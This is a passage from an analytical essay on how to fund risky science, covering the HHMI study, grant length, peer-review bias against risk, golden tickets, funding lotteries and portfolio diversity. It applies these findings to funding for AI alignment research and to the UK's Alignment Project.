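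The blog Nintil also prefers the 44% estimate to the 97% one, arguing that earlier trends are more likely to distort the larger figure. That seems backwards, because the simpler method behind the 44% estimate requires both groups to have been on the same trend. They were not, which is why Azoulay and colleagues added the weighting that produced the 97% estimate. But the weighting corrects only for measured differences, so the larger figure isn't clearly more reliable.

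Prestige could also explain part of the result, if other scientists cite HHMI investigators more because of their title. Azoulay and two other economists tested this separately with papers that investigators had published before their appointment. Citations to those papers rose only modestly after the appointment, so prestige probably explains little of the result.

Money is harder to rule out as an explanation. HHMI investigators had won about $4.3 million each in NIH funding by the end of the study, against $5.2 million for the controls, but they also had HHMI's generous research budgets. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues answer that if good ideas are scarce, papers per dollar is a poor measure of what a funder should want. They also note that extra money does not obviously explain why the investigators changed topics. Both replies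 are fair, but a public funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between one expensive scientist and several cheaper ones.

The investigators' students may also have made some of the extra discoveries. The 73 HHMI laboratories trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, about five times as many per laboratory as the controls did. Ambitious young scientists may well seek out HHMI laboratories. This would still be an effect of HHMI's terms, but a funder could not repeat it for everyone, since there are only so many outstanding students.

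HHMI investigators could still apply to the NIH, but reviewers gave their applications worse scores than those of the controls, although the investigators' published work was having more impact. This fits the view that HHMI's terms changed behaviour. Azoulay and colleagues take the worse scores as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration, but they acknowledge that people with a safe income may put less effort into their applications.

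HHMI's terms probably did some good, but the effect could be well under half of the headline figure for top papers. The study cannot separate the effect of longer funding from that of freedom, feedback, the soft landing or the extra money, because HHMI investigators received all of these. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that a public agency could copy the package cheaply. HHMI appoints only scientists of exceptional promise, its reviews take a lot of eminent people's time, and a government agency has to spread money across many institutions and defend its choices to politicians.

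### Public money for people

The NIH has tried something similar on a small scale with its Director's Pioneer Award, which gives individual scientists about $700,000 a year for up to five years. Nintil describes an official evaluation that compared the 35 people who won it between 2004 and 2006 with HHMI investigators, unsuccessful finalists, similar scientists on R01 grants and a random set of R01 holders. Ninety-four experts rated 1,923 of these scientists' papers without relying on citations. Taking the measures together, the Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI investigators, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random group.

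For the same money, random R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers as the Pioneers and, in most simulated portfolios, more citations in total. The Pioneers' best papers had more impact than the best papers from the random grants. But the evaluation doesn't show whether the Pioneers produced more of these high-impact papers per dollar, which is the important comparison for a funder that wants one lasting method out of sixty attempts.

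The Pioneers also had a firm five-year limit, while HHMI investigators had a median of 16 years of support. Nintil asks whether HHMI is therefore more generous than it needs to be. The experts rated the HHMI investigators' work slightly higher, so the extra years may have helped, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

An earlier report on the Pioneers found that seven of 21 had changed their planned research and six of 21 thought their project had failed. Of the unsuccessful applicants, 80% pursued their idea at least partly, with other money or none, and 24% did so in full. Much of what the award paid for might therefore have happened without it, though probably more slowly or on a smaller scale.

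A much larger trial is under way at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that pays for basic biology. Since 2015 it has offered the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), a single grant that covers all of a scientist's work in the institute's field for five years, compared with four for most of its R01s. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* explains that the institute may raise or cut the budget at renewal but generally promises not to end the award. In return, scientists with several grants may get less money overall, under a cap of $750,000 a year in direct costs. MIRA awards now make up over 60% of what NIGMS counts as R01-type grants, which shows that a public agency can fund scientists rather than single projects on a large scale.

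MIRA's early results look good. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, reported that 86% of MIRA applications succeeded in the first round of renewals, against 45.3% for R01s. Among scientists who had first won funding early in their careers, the rates were 72% and 33%. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) covers the same round. These rates mostly reflect the institute's promise not to cut people off, so they show that it kept its word but not that the science improved. Another issue of the newsletter reported that established MIRA holders published significantly more papers a year than comparable R01 holders and applied for fewer other NIH grants. However, scientists chose to enter the scheme, and those who expected to do well under it had more reason to join.

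Canada's health research agency put about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget into seven-year grants that funded people rather than projects, then closed the scheme because the money was unevenly distributed across sexes, fields and institutions. Nintil could find no analysis of whether the grants led to better science.

### Does a longer grant do it alone?

HHMI extended its standard appointment from five years to seven, saying that stable support lets scientists take more risk. The ideal way to isolate the effect of length would be to give thousands of scientists grants of random size and duration, but that would be extremely expensive. Existing grants don't vary enough to help, since very few run longer than six years. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, instead asked researchers about hypothetical grants.

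Researchers emailed a survey to 131,672 professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities. About 3% replied, giving 4,175 usable responses from all the main fields, including the humanities. Each professor imagined receiving an unexpected grant, with a value set at random between $100,000 and $2 million and a length set at random between two and ten years. The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from five options: taking on riskier projects, working faster, moving into new areas, expanding current projects and improving accuracy.

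Just over half of the professors chose riskier projects, but the length of the grant made almost no difference on average. Its effect differed by tenure, the permanent contract that American universities grant to established professors. When the grant was about 2.7 times as long, the share choosing riskier projects rose by about ten percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Since 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was close to zero, this implies a rise of roughly five points among tenured professors and a fall of similar size among the others, though the fall may well be noise. Myers and Tham suggest that universities judge untenured professors on a timetable that a few extra years of grant money do not change.

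Longer grants made professors of every kind care less about speed. If much of the hurry in science comes from chasing the next grant, longer grants could lead to slower and more careful work. But neither the length nor the size of a grant led more professors to choose accuracy, which only 17% chose.

To Myers and Tham's surprise, professors given larger hypothetical grants were more likely to expand their existing work, while those given smaller ones leaned towards new directions. The first pattern is statistically solid, but the second weakens once they adjust for the number of effects they tested. One explanation they offer is that a new line of work needs a particular person, such as a new postdoctoral researcher, and such people are too scarce for a laboratory to spend a lot on new work at once. A funder seeking exploration might therefore do better with many small starting grants than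 with a few large ones.

The effects were all small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about as much as funders vary them in practice, changed the share of professors choosing any given option by one or two percentage points. Moving from an R01 to a MIRA would change it by about one point.

In a second exercise, each professor compared a shorter grant of known value with a longer one and named the value at which the two would be equally attractive. Myers and Tham fitted the answers to a formula in which a grant's worth to a professor is proportional to

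A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where A is the amount, D is the number of years and γ measures how much the professor cares about money relative to time. The estimate of γ was about 0.77 for the whole sample and closer to 0.8 without the most extreme answers. At 0.8, a 1% increase in money is worth four times as much as a 1% increase in time. Professors would give up only about $50,000 of an average grant of $780,000 for an additional year. For a grant that lasted eight years instead of three and a half, they would accept a cut of about 22%.

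Professors were more willing to accept less money in exchange for a longer grant if their work needed little money, they found it harder to raise funds or they disliked risk. Longer, smaller grants meant to encourage boldness will therefore appeal most to cautious people. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably has more effect by changing who applies than by changing how the winners behave.

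Respondents neither gained nor lost money by their answers, and they may not know what they would do with a ten-year grant, having never had one. The survey also added a single grant to a career in which everything else stayed the same, while an HHMI appointment changes most of a scientist's funding at once. All of HHMI's investigators had tenure or were on track for it, and they got much more than extra years. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the survey does count against the idea that a funder can reproduce HHMI's results by extending its usual grant from three years to five. RePEc's *Kyle Roy Myers*, an entry in an index of economics papers, lists no journal version of the survey as of 2026, though such lists are often incomplete.

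### Evidence from tenure and from Europe

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi and colleagues, 2024) supports the link between job security and risk with evidence from real careers. American academics do more novel and riskier research after winning tenure. The change is closely tied to the year of tenure, even among people at the same career stage who won it at different times, so age alone can't explain it. Academics also write fewer highly cited papers after tenure. Those in laboratory sciences publish about as much as before, while those in fields such as mathematics and sociology publish much less.

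That last result differs sharply from HHMI's, where exploration came with more highly cited papers. Manso's theory suggests this may be because tenure protects people who fail but does little to reward later success, whereas HHMI's second review was demanding. Similarly, people on a fixed wage in the lemonade experiment explored a fair amount but learned less from it. The difference could also arise because HHMI investigators are a tiny elite, unlike most tenured professors.

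*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a 2022 study of European Research Council grants by Veugelers and colleagues. Early-career winners became more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but senior winners did not. This seems to contradict Myers and Tham, who found that only tenured professors responded. However, Veugelers and colleagues measured the effect of winning a prestigious grant, while Myers and Tham measured the effect of a few more years of funding. A young researcher who wins such a grant may find it much easier to get a permanent job, which could make the risk bearable.

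Other evidence on grant length mostly measures whether people stay in research. The US National Cancer Institute adds two years to a normal five-year R01 for selected early-career scientists. *From improvised to intentional*, an article on physician-scientists' careers, credits the scheme with a rise of nearly 40% in the rate at which they won a second R01. Keeping people in the field is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether they took more risks.

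Unusually stable funding can also produce work that citations undervalue. The NIH employs some scientists directly, and they don't have to apply for grants. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* compares 1,594 of their projects with 97,054 outside grants from 2009 to 2019. The outside grants yielded more papers and citations per dollar, but the in-house work had more influence per dollar on later clinical research, which is the result that matters most to a health agency.

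### Can a chain of short grants do the same job?

Grant length might matter little if researchers can count on renewal. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) explains that an R01 lasts four or five years and that scientists normally expect to renew it, so a single project can span several grants. R01s have also become longer since the period covered by Azoulay and colleagues' data, and by 2015 four-fifths of them ran for four or five years. This has removed some of the contrast between the NIH and HHMI, and the remaining differences lie mostly in how they treat failure.

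Short grants also let a funder stop supporting a project sooner. Michael Lauer, then the NIH official in charge of grants to outside scientists, defended an eight-year award that depended on a review after five years because the review made it easier to end funding. He said the NIH would be a poor steward of taxpayers' money if it supported unproductive scientists for long periods. Carnehl and colleagues find that releasing a grant in stages encourages recipients to use it productively. Long grants also leave less of a fixed budget for other grants. When Australia's medical research council raised the share of its project grants lasting four or five years from 11% in 2012 to 40% in 2015, the success rate for applications fell to a record low of 13.7%, and the longer grants may explain part of the drop.

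An extreme version of this view comes from a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which Nintil discusses. To get the most breakthroughs, the funder in the model starts many projects and quickly drops those that show little promise. Nintil objects that the model treats the list of projects as given. In practice, researchers decide what to propose based on how the funder behaves, and someone with an idea that needs six years to show results won't propose it to a funder known for stopping projects after one.

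A series of short grants can replace a long one only if the grants keep being renewed. Suppose a scientist needs twenty years of funding, in four five-year grants, and NIGMS renewal rates stay the same throughout. The chance of winning three renewals in a row is about 9% at the R01 rate and 64% at the MIRA rate. This estimate is rough, since refused applicants can try again or find other money, and people who have succeeded once are probably more likely to succeed again. It still shows how much depends on the renewal rate. HHMI's investigators had about a 61% chance of passing both of their first two reviews.

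Gaps between grants also harm research. Scientists with R01 grants usually apply for renewal about a year before the money ends so that they have time to resubmit after a rejection. In earlier work, Tham and others found that interruptions make it harder for laboratories to keep skilled staff. *Science, interrupted* reports that funding delays reduce research activity but that having more than one grant helps. Professors can often get through a gap on a university salary, but their staff usually can't.

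Myers and Tham's finding that professors place little value on longer grants may have the same explanation, since people who expect to win another grant don't need the current one to be long. The professors in the study mostly had permanent jobs and had other places to apply. Someone without either might value an extra year much more.

### What carries over to alignment researchers

None of these studies covered alignment researchers. Many alignment researchers lack tenure, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers on short contracts, and staff at small non-profits. The survey's finding about untenured professors is a warning for all three groups, but it applies to each differently.

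A funder cannot postpone an assistant professor's tenure decision by making a grant longer. A postdoctoral researcher may have a two-year contract on someone else's five-year grant, so the grant's length helps only if the contract matches it. A funder could make that a condition. At a non-profit with a single grant, staff jobs depend on that grant, so a longer one directly gives them job security, as tenure does for a professor. Longer grants may therefore change behaviour more at non-profits than Myers and Tham's results suggest, although nobody has tested this.

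HHMI's two-year phase-down looks like the easiest part of its terms to copy, and it addresses the worry that a failed project will leave a researcher without an income. If a funder gave five-year awards, declined to renew 15.5% of them and paid those people in full for two more years, the guarantee would add about 6% to the cost of the awards. If it declined to renew half, the guarantee would add 20%. Paying only salaries during those two years, not computing, would cost less.

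Funding people instead of projects is harder to copy in alignment. HHMI could look for scientists who had already led several highly cited papers, but alignment is a young field and few people in it have such a record. The economists and mathematicians whom governments want to attract have records in other subjects, which may be good evidence of ability but are weaker evidence that they will choose useful alignment problems. A funder could start people on modest project grants and move those who do well to personal funding that lets them change topic. This would also fit the survey's tentative evidence that smaller grants encourage people to start something new.

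Alignment researchers probably differ in how they weigh money against time. Professors whose work was expensive cared more about money, so a team that trains models would probably prefer more computing power to an extra year of funding. A theorist who mainly needs a salary and uninterrupted time might prefer the extra year. A single standard length and budget would suit one of them badly, and a funder could easily let applicants choose between a shorter, larger grant and a longer, smaller one.

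The gains from HHMI's funding took four to five years to appear, in a field where a good method stays useful for decades. Alignment funders should expect early results to look no better than those of ordinary grants, and they may not be able to wait as long to find out whether patient funding worked.

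## How should a funder choose among long shots?

Most public funders choose projects by peer review, and scientists have complained for decades that it favours safe work. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Institute for High-Reward Research* lists some famous cases. On the day Carol Greider won the Nobel Prize, an NIH panel rejected her work on the enzyme telomerase for lack of preliminary data. The University of Pennsylvania repeatedly demoted Katalin Karikó because she could not win NIH grants, years before her research on mRNA contributed to several Covid vaccines. These cases show that panels make bad mistakes, but not how often, because nobody collects stories about proposals that were rightly rejected.

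### Does peer review penalise risk?

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), Pierre Azoulay, who also led the HHMI study, and Greenblatt examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's R01 grants between 1980 and 2015 to see which ones the NIH renewed. Outside researchers cannot normally see rejected applications or reviewers' scores, so Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred how risky each project was from the papers it produced.

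They used four measures. One is the gap in citations between a project's most-cited and least-cited papers, since a risky project should produce both hits and flops. Another is disruption, which is high when later papers cite a project's work but not the earlier work it built on. The other two count pairs of the keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. One counts pairs that were new to the scientist in the past five years, and the other counts pairs that were absent from the proposals of other scientists funded through the same review panel. The table shows how renewal rates differed, in percentage points, from those of projects in the middle of the range, after adjusting for the scientist's age, record, institution and field.

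| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Change of direction | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Distance from other scientists | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

The NIH renewed 45.2% of all grants, so a gap of 9.5 percentage points means about a fifth fewer renewals. On every measure the safest projects gained more than the riskiest ones lost, so the NIH seems to reward caution at least as much as it punishes risk-taking. The penalty for risk appears across the NIH's institutes, has been fairly stable over time and doesn't shrink when a scientist comes back for a second or third renewal.

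The result for changes of direction suggests that openly approving risky work at the start does little to protect it. Scientists who won a grant by proposing to move away from their earlier work, and then did so, lost about as much at renewal as scientists who changed direction without having proposed it.

Novel projects, those whose keyword pairs had first appeared in the medical literature only recently, were more likely to win renewal, by about as much as risky projects were less likely to. This is the best evidence that funders should treat novelty and risk separately. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests funding some researchers by lottery if they score high enough on scientific novelty, but NIH panels already favor novelty.

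These are correlations, and Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. Risky projects might have been worse in ways that reviewers could see but citation counts don't measure. But the study leaves out grants that produced no papers and scientists whom the NIH turned down at the outset, and both omissions probably make the penalty look smaller than it is.

Some penalty for risky proposals may be justified. Azoulay and Greenblatt concede that extra scrutiny can filter out projects that would fail without teaching anyone anything. Scientists are often overconfident about their own ideas, and public funding officials have to show politicians a steady record. But the study gives two reasons to think the penalty is too large.

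A funder should be most willing to take risks when it knows least about what a project could be worth, as with a newcomer or a new field. Yet on most of the measures, the penalty for risky work was larger for first-time and early-career grant holders and smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences, though there were too few members to be sure of the second result. The penalty was also larger in newer areas of research when risk was measured by changes of direction or distance from other scientists. On the other two measures, it was about the same in newer and older areas.

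The other reason comes from patents. Among the grants that the NIH renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, so the NIH probably set them a higher bar for renewal. This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If a bank demands more of one group of borrowers, the members of that group who get loans will repay them more reliably than other borrowers.

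The patent result is weaker than it looks. It reversed for the measure based on best and worst papers when Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for how productive the project had been before renewal. It also compares averages, which a few enormous successes could raise, whereas a funder needs to know how the risky projects it narrowly rejected would have done. In alignment, a method for keeping models honest might be very valuable and never appear in a patent. The penalty for risk looks real and probably somewhat too large, but nobody can say by how much.

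### Backing proposals that divide reviewers

Part of the problem may be how funders combine reviewers' scores. At the NIH, reviewers score each proposal from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Officials average the scores and fund proposals in order until the money runs out, departing from that order only about 5% of the time. A bold proposal that half the panel loves and half dislikes will usually lose to one that everybody thinks is quite good. Discussion can make this worse. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a field experiment by Lane and colleagues, who found that seeing other reviewers' bad scores worsens a reviewer's own score more than seeing good ones improves it.

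Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to take the official's place and rank four proposals by funding priority, four times over, with different proposals each time. They saw the titles and abstracts of real NIH grants, along with thirty invented scores for each and the scores' average and spread. The economists varied the scores by design, so a preference for divisive proposals could not simply reflect better science in the abstracts.

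On average, the participants preferred proposals that divided reviewers. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in return for a variance 1 point higher. (Variance measures how widely scores are spread, as the average squared distance from the mean.) For example, suppose the scale is reversed so that 9 is best, and ten reviewers all give one proposal a 7. Another proposal gets five 9s and five 4s, for an average of 6.5, so the NIH would rank it lower. But its variance is 6.25, which is worth about 0.6 points to these scientists, so they would rank it just above the first.

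The scientists closest to a proposal's subject had the strongest preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed about. This is surprising because earlier studies found that experts judge work in their own area more harshly. When the economists cut the budget in a separate experiment, participants tended to drop the divisive proposals, but they did not add many when the budget grew. That fits the common complaint that scarce money makes funders cautious. The closest experts' preferences, applied to real and simulated panel scores, would have changed the funding decision for about 10% of proposals, compared with about 5% for the preferences of the whole sample.

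The main objection is that the experiment shows what scientists want but not whether it works. Divisive proposals may lead to more breakthroughs, but outsiders cannot check because neither the NIH nor the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives them individual reviewers' scores. The closest evidence on results that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite is Luca Gius's finding that disagreement among the judges of venture competitions predicted which start-ups would succeed. But success is much easier to observe in start-ups than in science, and judges of business plans may disagree for different reasons than scientific reviewers do.

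A funder that took the scientists' preferences literally would also create an odd incentive. Suppose nine reviewers give a proposal 9 and the tenth gives it 5. Its average is 8.6 and its variance 1.44, for a weighted total of about 8.74. If the tenth reviewer gives it 1 instead, the average falls to 8.2 but the variance rises to 5.76, so the harshest possible review slightly raises the total, to about 8.78. Dropping each proposal's lowest score, an option that Azoulay and Greenblatt mention, would be simpler and would protect a proposal from one hostile reader without rewarding harsh reviews.

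### Golden tickets

A golden ticket goes further and lets a single reviewer send a proposal through when the rest of the panel is lukewarm. The Villum Foundation, a Danish private funder, piloted the idea in 2017 together with anonymous applications, and the NSF has since begun its own pilot, as Science|Business reported. The NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said reviewers can use the ticket when they see something potentially transformative in a proposal, and acknowledged that panels seeking consensus sometimes produce "a certain regression to the mean".

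The mechanism works because tickets are scarce. A reviewer who can give any number of proposals a high score gives up nothing by doing so, but one with a single ticket has to decide which proposal deserves it most. Suppose one scientist in ten would love a proposal and the rest would think it mediocre. Its average score would be too low for funding, but if ten independent reviewers read it, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will love it. That reviewer may still use the ticket on another proposal.

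A ticket gives one reviewer roughly the authority over one proposal that a programme director has over a whole programme, so it has the same weakness that one person's judgement can be biased. Carnehl and colleagues point out that panel members already have a reason to inflate scores in their own field, since good scores can bring the field more money. In alignment, where many qualified reviewers know each other, some tickets would go to friends and to the reviewer's own school of thought. Anonymous applications reduce this risk, though people in a small field can often guess who wrote what. A funder could also ask the ticket holder to sign a short public explanation of the choice.

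The evidence on golden tickets is thin. In 2026 the NSF announced that it would rigorously test whether changes to review methods, grant length and funding speed improve the quality and ambition of research. Its pilots include ways to rescue unconventional proposals that consensus panels would pass over. Until it has results, the case for golden tickets rests on their logic and their low cost. A funder can try them by reserving a few awards in each round.

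### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise hopeless proposals but cannot rank the rest reliably, a funder could let them reject the hopeless ones and choose among the others at random. An economic model by Carnehl and colleagues supports something close to this. In the model, applicants know how good their own projects are, and the funder can check any claim by paying for an in-depth review. The funder does best by setting a high bar and asking applicants to rate their own projects. If anyone claims to clear the bar, it checks the highest claim and funds that applicant if the claim is true. If nobody does, it draws lots without paying for a review. The more expensive the reviews and the more alike the applicants, the more often the funder should use the lottery. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce and their time is expensive, so this argument should apply strongly to alignment.

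Austria's national science fund, the FWF, runs a programme called 1000 Ideas for research that ordinary grants would probably not support. It offers between €50,000 and €175,000 for up to two years. Board members check anonymous applications for plausibility, an international jury decides which of the remaining ones deserve funding, and a lottery makes the final choice. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which was done for the FWF, compares the programme with the fund's standard project grants.

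The study found that the lottery changed who won. Applicants' past citations mattered less, while unusual combinations of fields in their earlier work mattered more. A random draw can't favour unusual work, so the change presumably came from removing the final ranking, in which juries tend to rely on reputation. Citations to the funded work were also more widely spread than for standard grants, which is what a funder of risky research should want. After an original investment of €16.32 million, winners secured €47.5 million in further grants, though some of them would have won some of that money anyway.

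About a fifth of the winners reported that their original approach had not worked as planned. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share at about a quarter. Either figure seems low for a programme meant to fund long shots. The jury may have filtered out the riskiest ideas, or scientists may be generous in deciding what counts as working. Nearly two-thirds of the winners said their projects had produced valuable insights even when the original hypothesis was unsupported, and most did not report trouble publishing. If alignment projects fail as often as their funders seem to expect, a scheme with an 80% success rate is probably choosing too cautiously.

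The main British trial is at the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022 it has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery among the applications that its fellows judge to meet a quality threshold, which about 60% do. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications have risen by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100. The share of awards that went to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Almost all of that increase came from a change in who applied, as their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%.

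The surge in applications illustrates the main objection to lotteries. Carnehl and colleagues explain that a noisier selection process gives weak applicants a better chance, so more of them apply. The British Academy's numbers are only partly consistent with this. Sixty per cent of 1,100 is 660, so more applications now pass the threshold than the Academy used to receive in total. Unless the fellows have become more lenient, the lottery attracted good applicants as well as weak ones. But more good applicants now write a proposal and get nothing, and assessors have more applications to read, although the Academy had hoped to reduce their burden.

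Lotteries also give applicants less reason to improve their proposals once they expect to clear the threshold. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model by Augias and Perez-Richet in which applicants can invest in the quality of their projects. When competition is tough, the funder in this model does best with a demanding fixed standard and gains nothing from adding a lottery. A lottery saves time if applicants would otherwise have spent another week polishing the prose, but the funder loses useful information if they would have run a small experiment to see whether the idea was plausible.

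The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028 because the grants last up to two years, so three years was too short to see their results. A lottery does at least allow an unusually fair test of whether grants work, since the losers have passed the same quality check as the winners. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared the later publications of its winners and losers in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, which is enough to detect only large effects.

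Testing whether lotteries produce more breakthroughs would be much harder. Suppose 3% of projects chosen by ordinary peer review succeed and another method would double this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a funder would need about 1,500 grants, half chosen by each method. The Alignment Project made sixty awards in its first round, and at that rate the test would take 25 rounds. An alignment funder therefore can't learn from its own successes which method is best. It has to rely on evidence from larger funders and watch for earlier signs, such as changes in the mix of applications.

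### Choosing sixty projects together

A funder that judges proposals one at a time can end up with a bad portfolio, whether it uses scores, tickets or drawing lots, because many alignment projects depend on the same guess about what future AI systems will be like.

Suppose a funder makes sixty grants, each with an independent 3% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 60 × 0.03 = 1.8, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. Now suppose that all sixty rest on one premise that is 50% likely to be wrong. If the premise is right, each project has a 6% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 3% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still 1.8, but the chance of at least one falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.94⁶⁰), or about 49%.

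Each project has the same 3% chance in both portfolios, so a reviewer can see the danger only by looking at all sixty together. The table shows what happens if the funder spreads the same sixty grants over several premises, each 50% likely to be wrong.

| How the sixty projects are divided | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All on one premise | 1.8 | 49% |
| Thirty on each of two unrelated premises | 1.8 | 67% |
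| Ten on each of six unrelated premises | 1.8 | 79% |
| Thirty on each of two opposite premises | 1.8 | 84% |
| No shared premises | 1.8 | 84% |

Splitting projects between two opposite premises protects a funder as well as choosing projects that share no premises, because one of the two premises must be right. For example, a funder could back thirty projects that assume future models will write out their reasoning in readable words and thirty that assume they won't.

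Diversity can be worth some loss of quality. Suppose a funder has all sixty projects on one premise and replaces thirty of them with weaker projects on an unrelated premise, each with only a 3% chance of success even if that premise is right. The expected number of successes falls from 1.8 to 1.35, but the chance of at least one rises from 49% to about 60%. A funder that ranked proposals on individual merit would never make that swap. The swap makes sense if the first lasting method would be worth far more than a second, but not if alignment needs many partial methods that add up, so the funder should settle which of these it believes before deciding how much to diversify.

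There are still good reasons to cluster projects. Teams with a common approach can share tools and check each other's results, and each team's failures are evidence about the others' chances. Wu shows that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, a failed attempt at one approach should also change a researcher's opinion of every other approach. Likewise, if all sixty projects rest on one premise and the first thirty fail, the chance that the premise is right falls from 50% to about 14%, so the funder should probably move the remaining money elsewhere. If the projects were independent, thirty failures would be no reason to give up on the rest. Starting projects in stages therefore recovers some of what a concentrated portfolio loses, but it takes time.

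All these probabilities are invented, and real premises are rarely fully right or wrong. But many alignment projects do share assumptions. One is that the misbehaviour researchers deliberately train into a small model today resembles misbehaviour that would arise on its own in a much more capable one. Another is that future systems will be built and trained roughly as language models are now. A funder could ask applicants to state what must be true of future AI systems for their results to matter, and then count how many of its projects depend on each assumption.

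The selection method affects this balance too. Ranking by average score favours whichever premise most reviewers currently believe. A lottery reproduces the mix among the fundable applications, so if 70% of those share a premise, about 70% of the awards will too. A funder can change that mix by holding a separate draw for each group, but it should fix each group's budget in advance. Carnehl and colleagues describe a problem with dividing money between fields according to how much applicants request, as funders such as the European Research Council do. Fields where evaluation is noisier attract more applications, which brings them more money, which attracts still more applications.

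The NSF also calls its new approach to grants portfolio-based, but by that it mainly means matching the length and type of each grant to the research. This is sensible, though sixty well-matched grants could still all depend on the same assumption.

### Can experts tell which alignment proposals are good?

The argument for lotteries depends on how well reviewers can judge proposals, and there is now some direct evidence on this for alignment research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Building the test first required measuring how much human experts agree.

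One study used a Claude model to write 135 proposals, based on questions that might have motivated 93 real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people reading each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It rose to 68% only when the researcher had also reported strong confidence, as in 65 of the 353 comparisons. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. A more conventional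 calculation, possible for only 50 of those pairs, gives 83%.

The 77% figure therefore measures agreement on easy cases. It suggests that experts can tell a proposal they think clearly good from one they think clearly bad. The 53% figure is probably a better guide to a funder's hardest decisions, which concern proposals close to the cut-off. This supports using reviewers to reject weak proposals and perhaps pick out a few exceptional ones, then choosing among the rest by lottery.

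The test may understate what careful reviewers can do. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The proposals had also all passed several rounds of automatic selection, so they were probably closer in quality than real applications would be. Some of the researchers were judging work outside their specialism.

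Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so the experts may also have agreed on proposals that would have failed. Even in medicine, where panels have decades of results to learn from, the evidence on whether peer review predicts scientific impact is mixed, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt. Alignment reviewers have to judge how a method will work on systems that don't exist yet, and they rarely find out whether they were right.

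Transcripts of the discussions show that about a third of the researchers' disagreements came from misreading a proposal, finding the text confusing or not knowing about earlier work. Funders who want to reward disagreement may therefore be rewarding a good deal of noise. They could ask reviewers to clear up factual mistakes first and count only the disagreement that remains, as long as reviewers don't feel pressed to agree.

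Another 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. A wrong expectation of this kind can make a whole portfolio fail at once. Averaging the reviewers' scores would hide such a dispute without settling it. A funder that learns its reviewers are split over one of these expectations has a good reason to back projects on both sides.

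AI models cannot yet replace the reviewers. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the others did no better than chance, including some that lead on other kinds of task. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals written for different questions, and it improved when it had more time to reason. A funder could reasonably try using a model to catch a reviewer's misreading or find an earlier paper that everyone has missed, but should not let one rank the proposals.

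## What terms does the UK's Alignment Project set?

AISI opened the Alignment Project, the largest government-led round of grants for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It received more than 800 proposals. The first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller donors had joined and the total had risen to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

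Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about 7.5% of all applications. The funded projects come from eight countries. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

### What a proposal had to show

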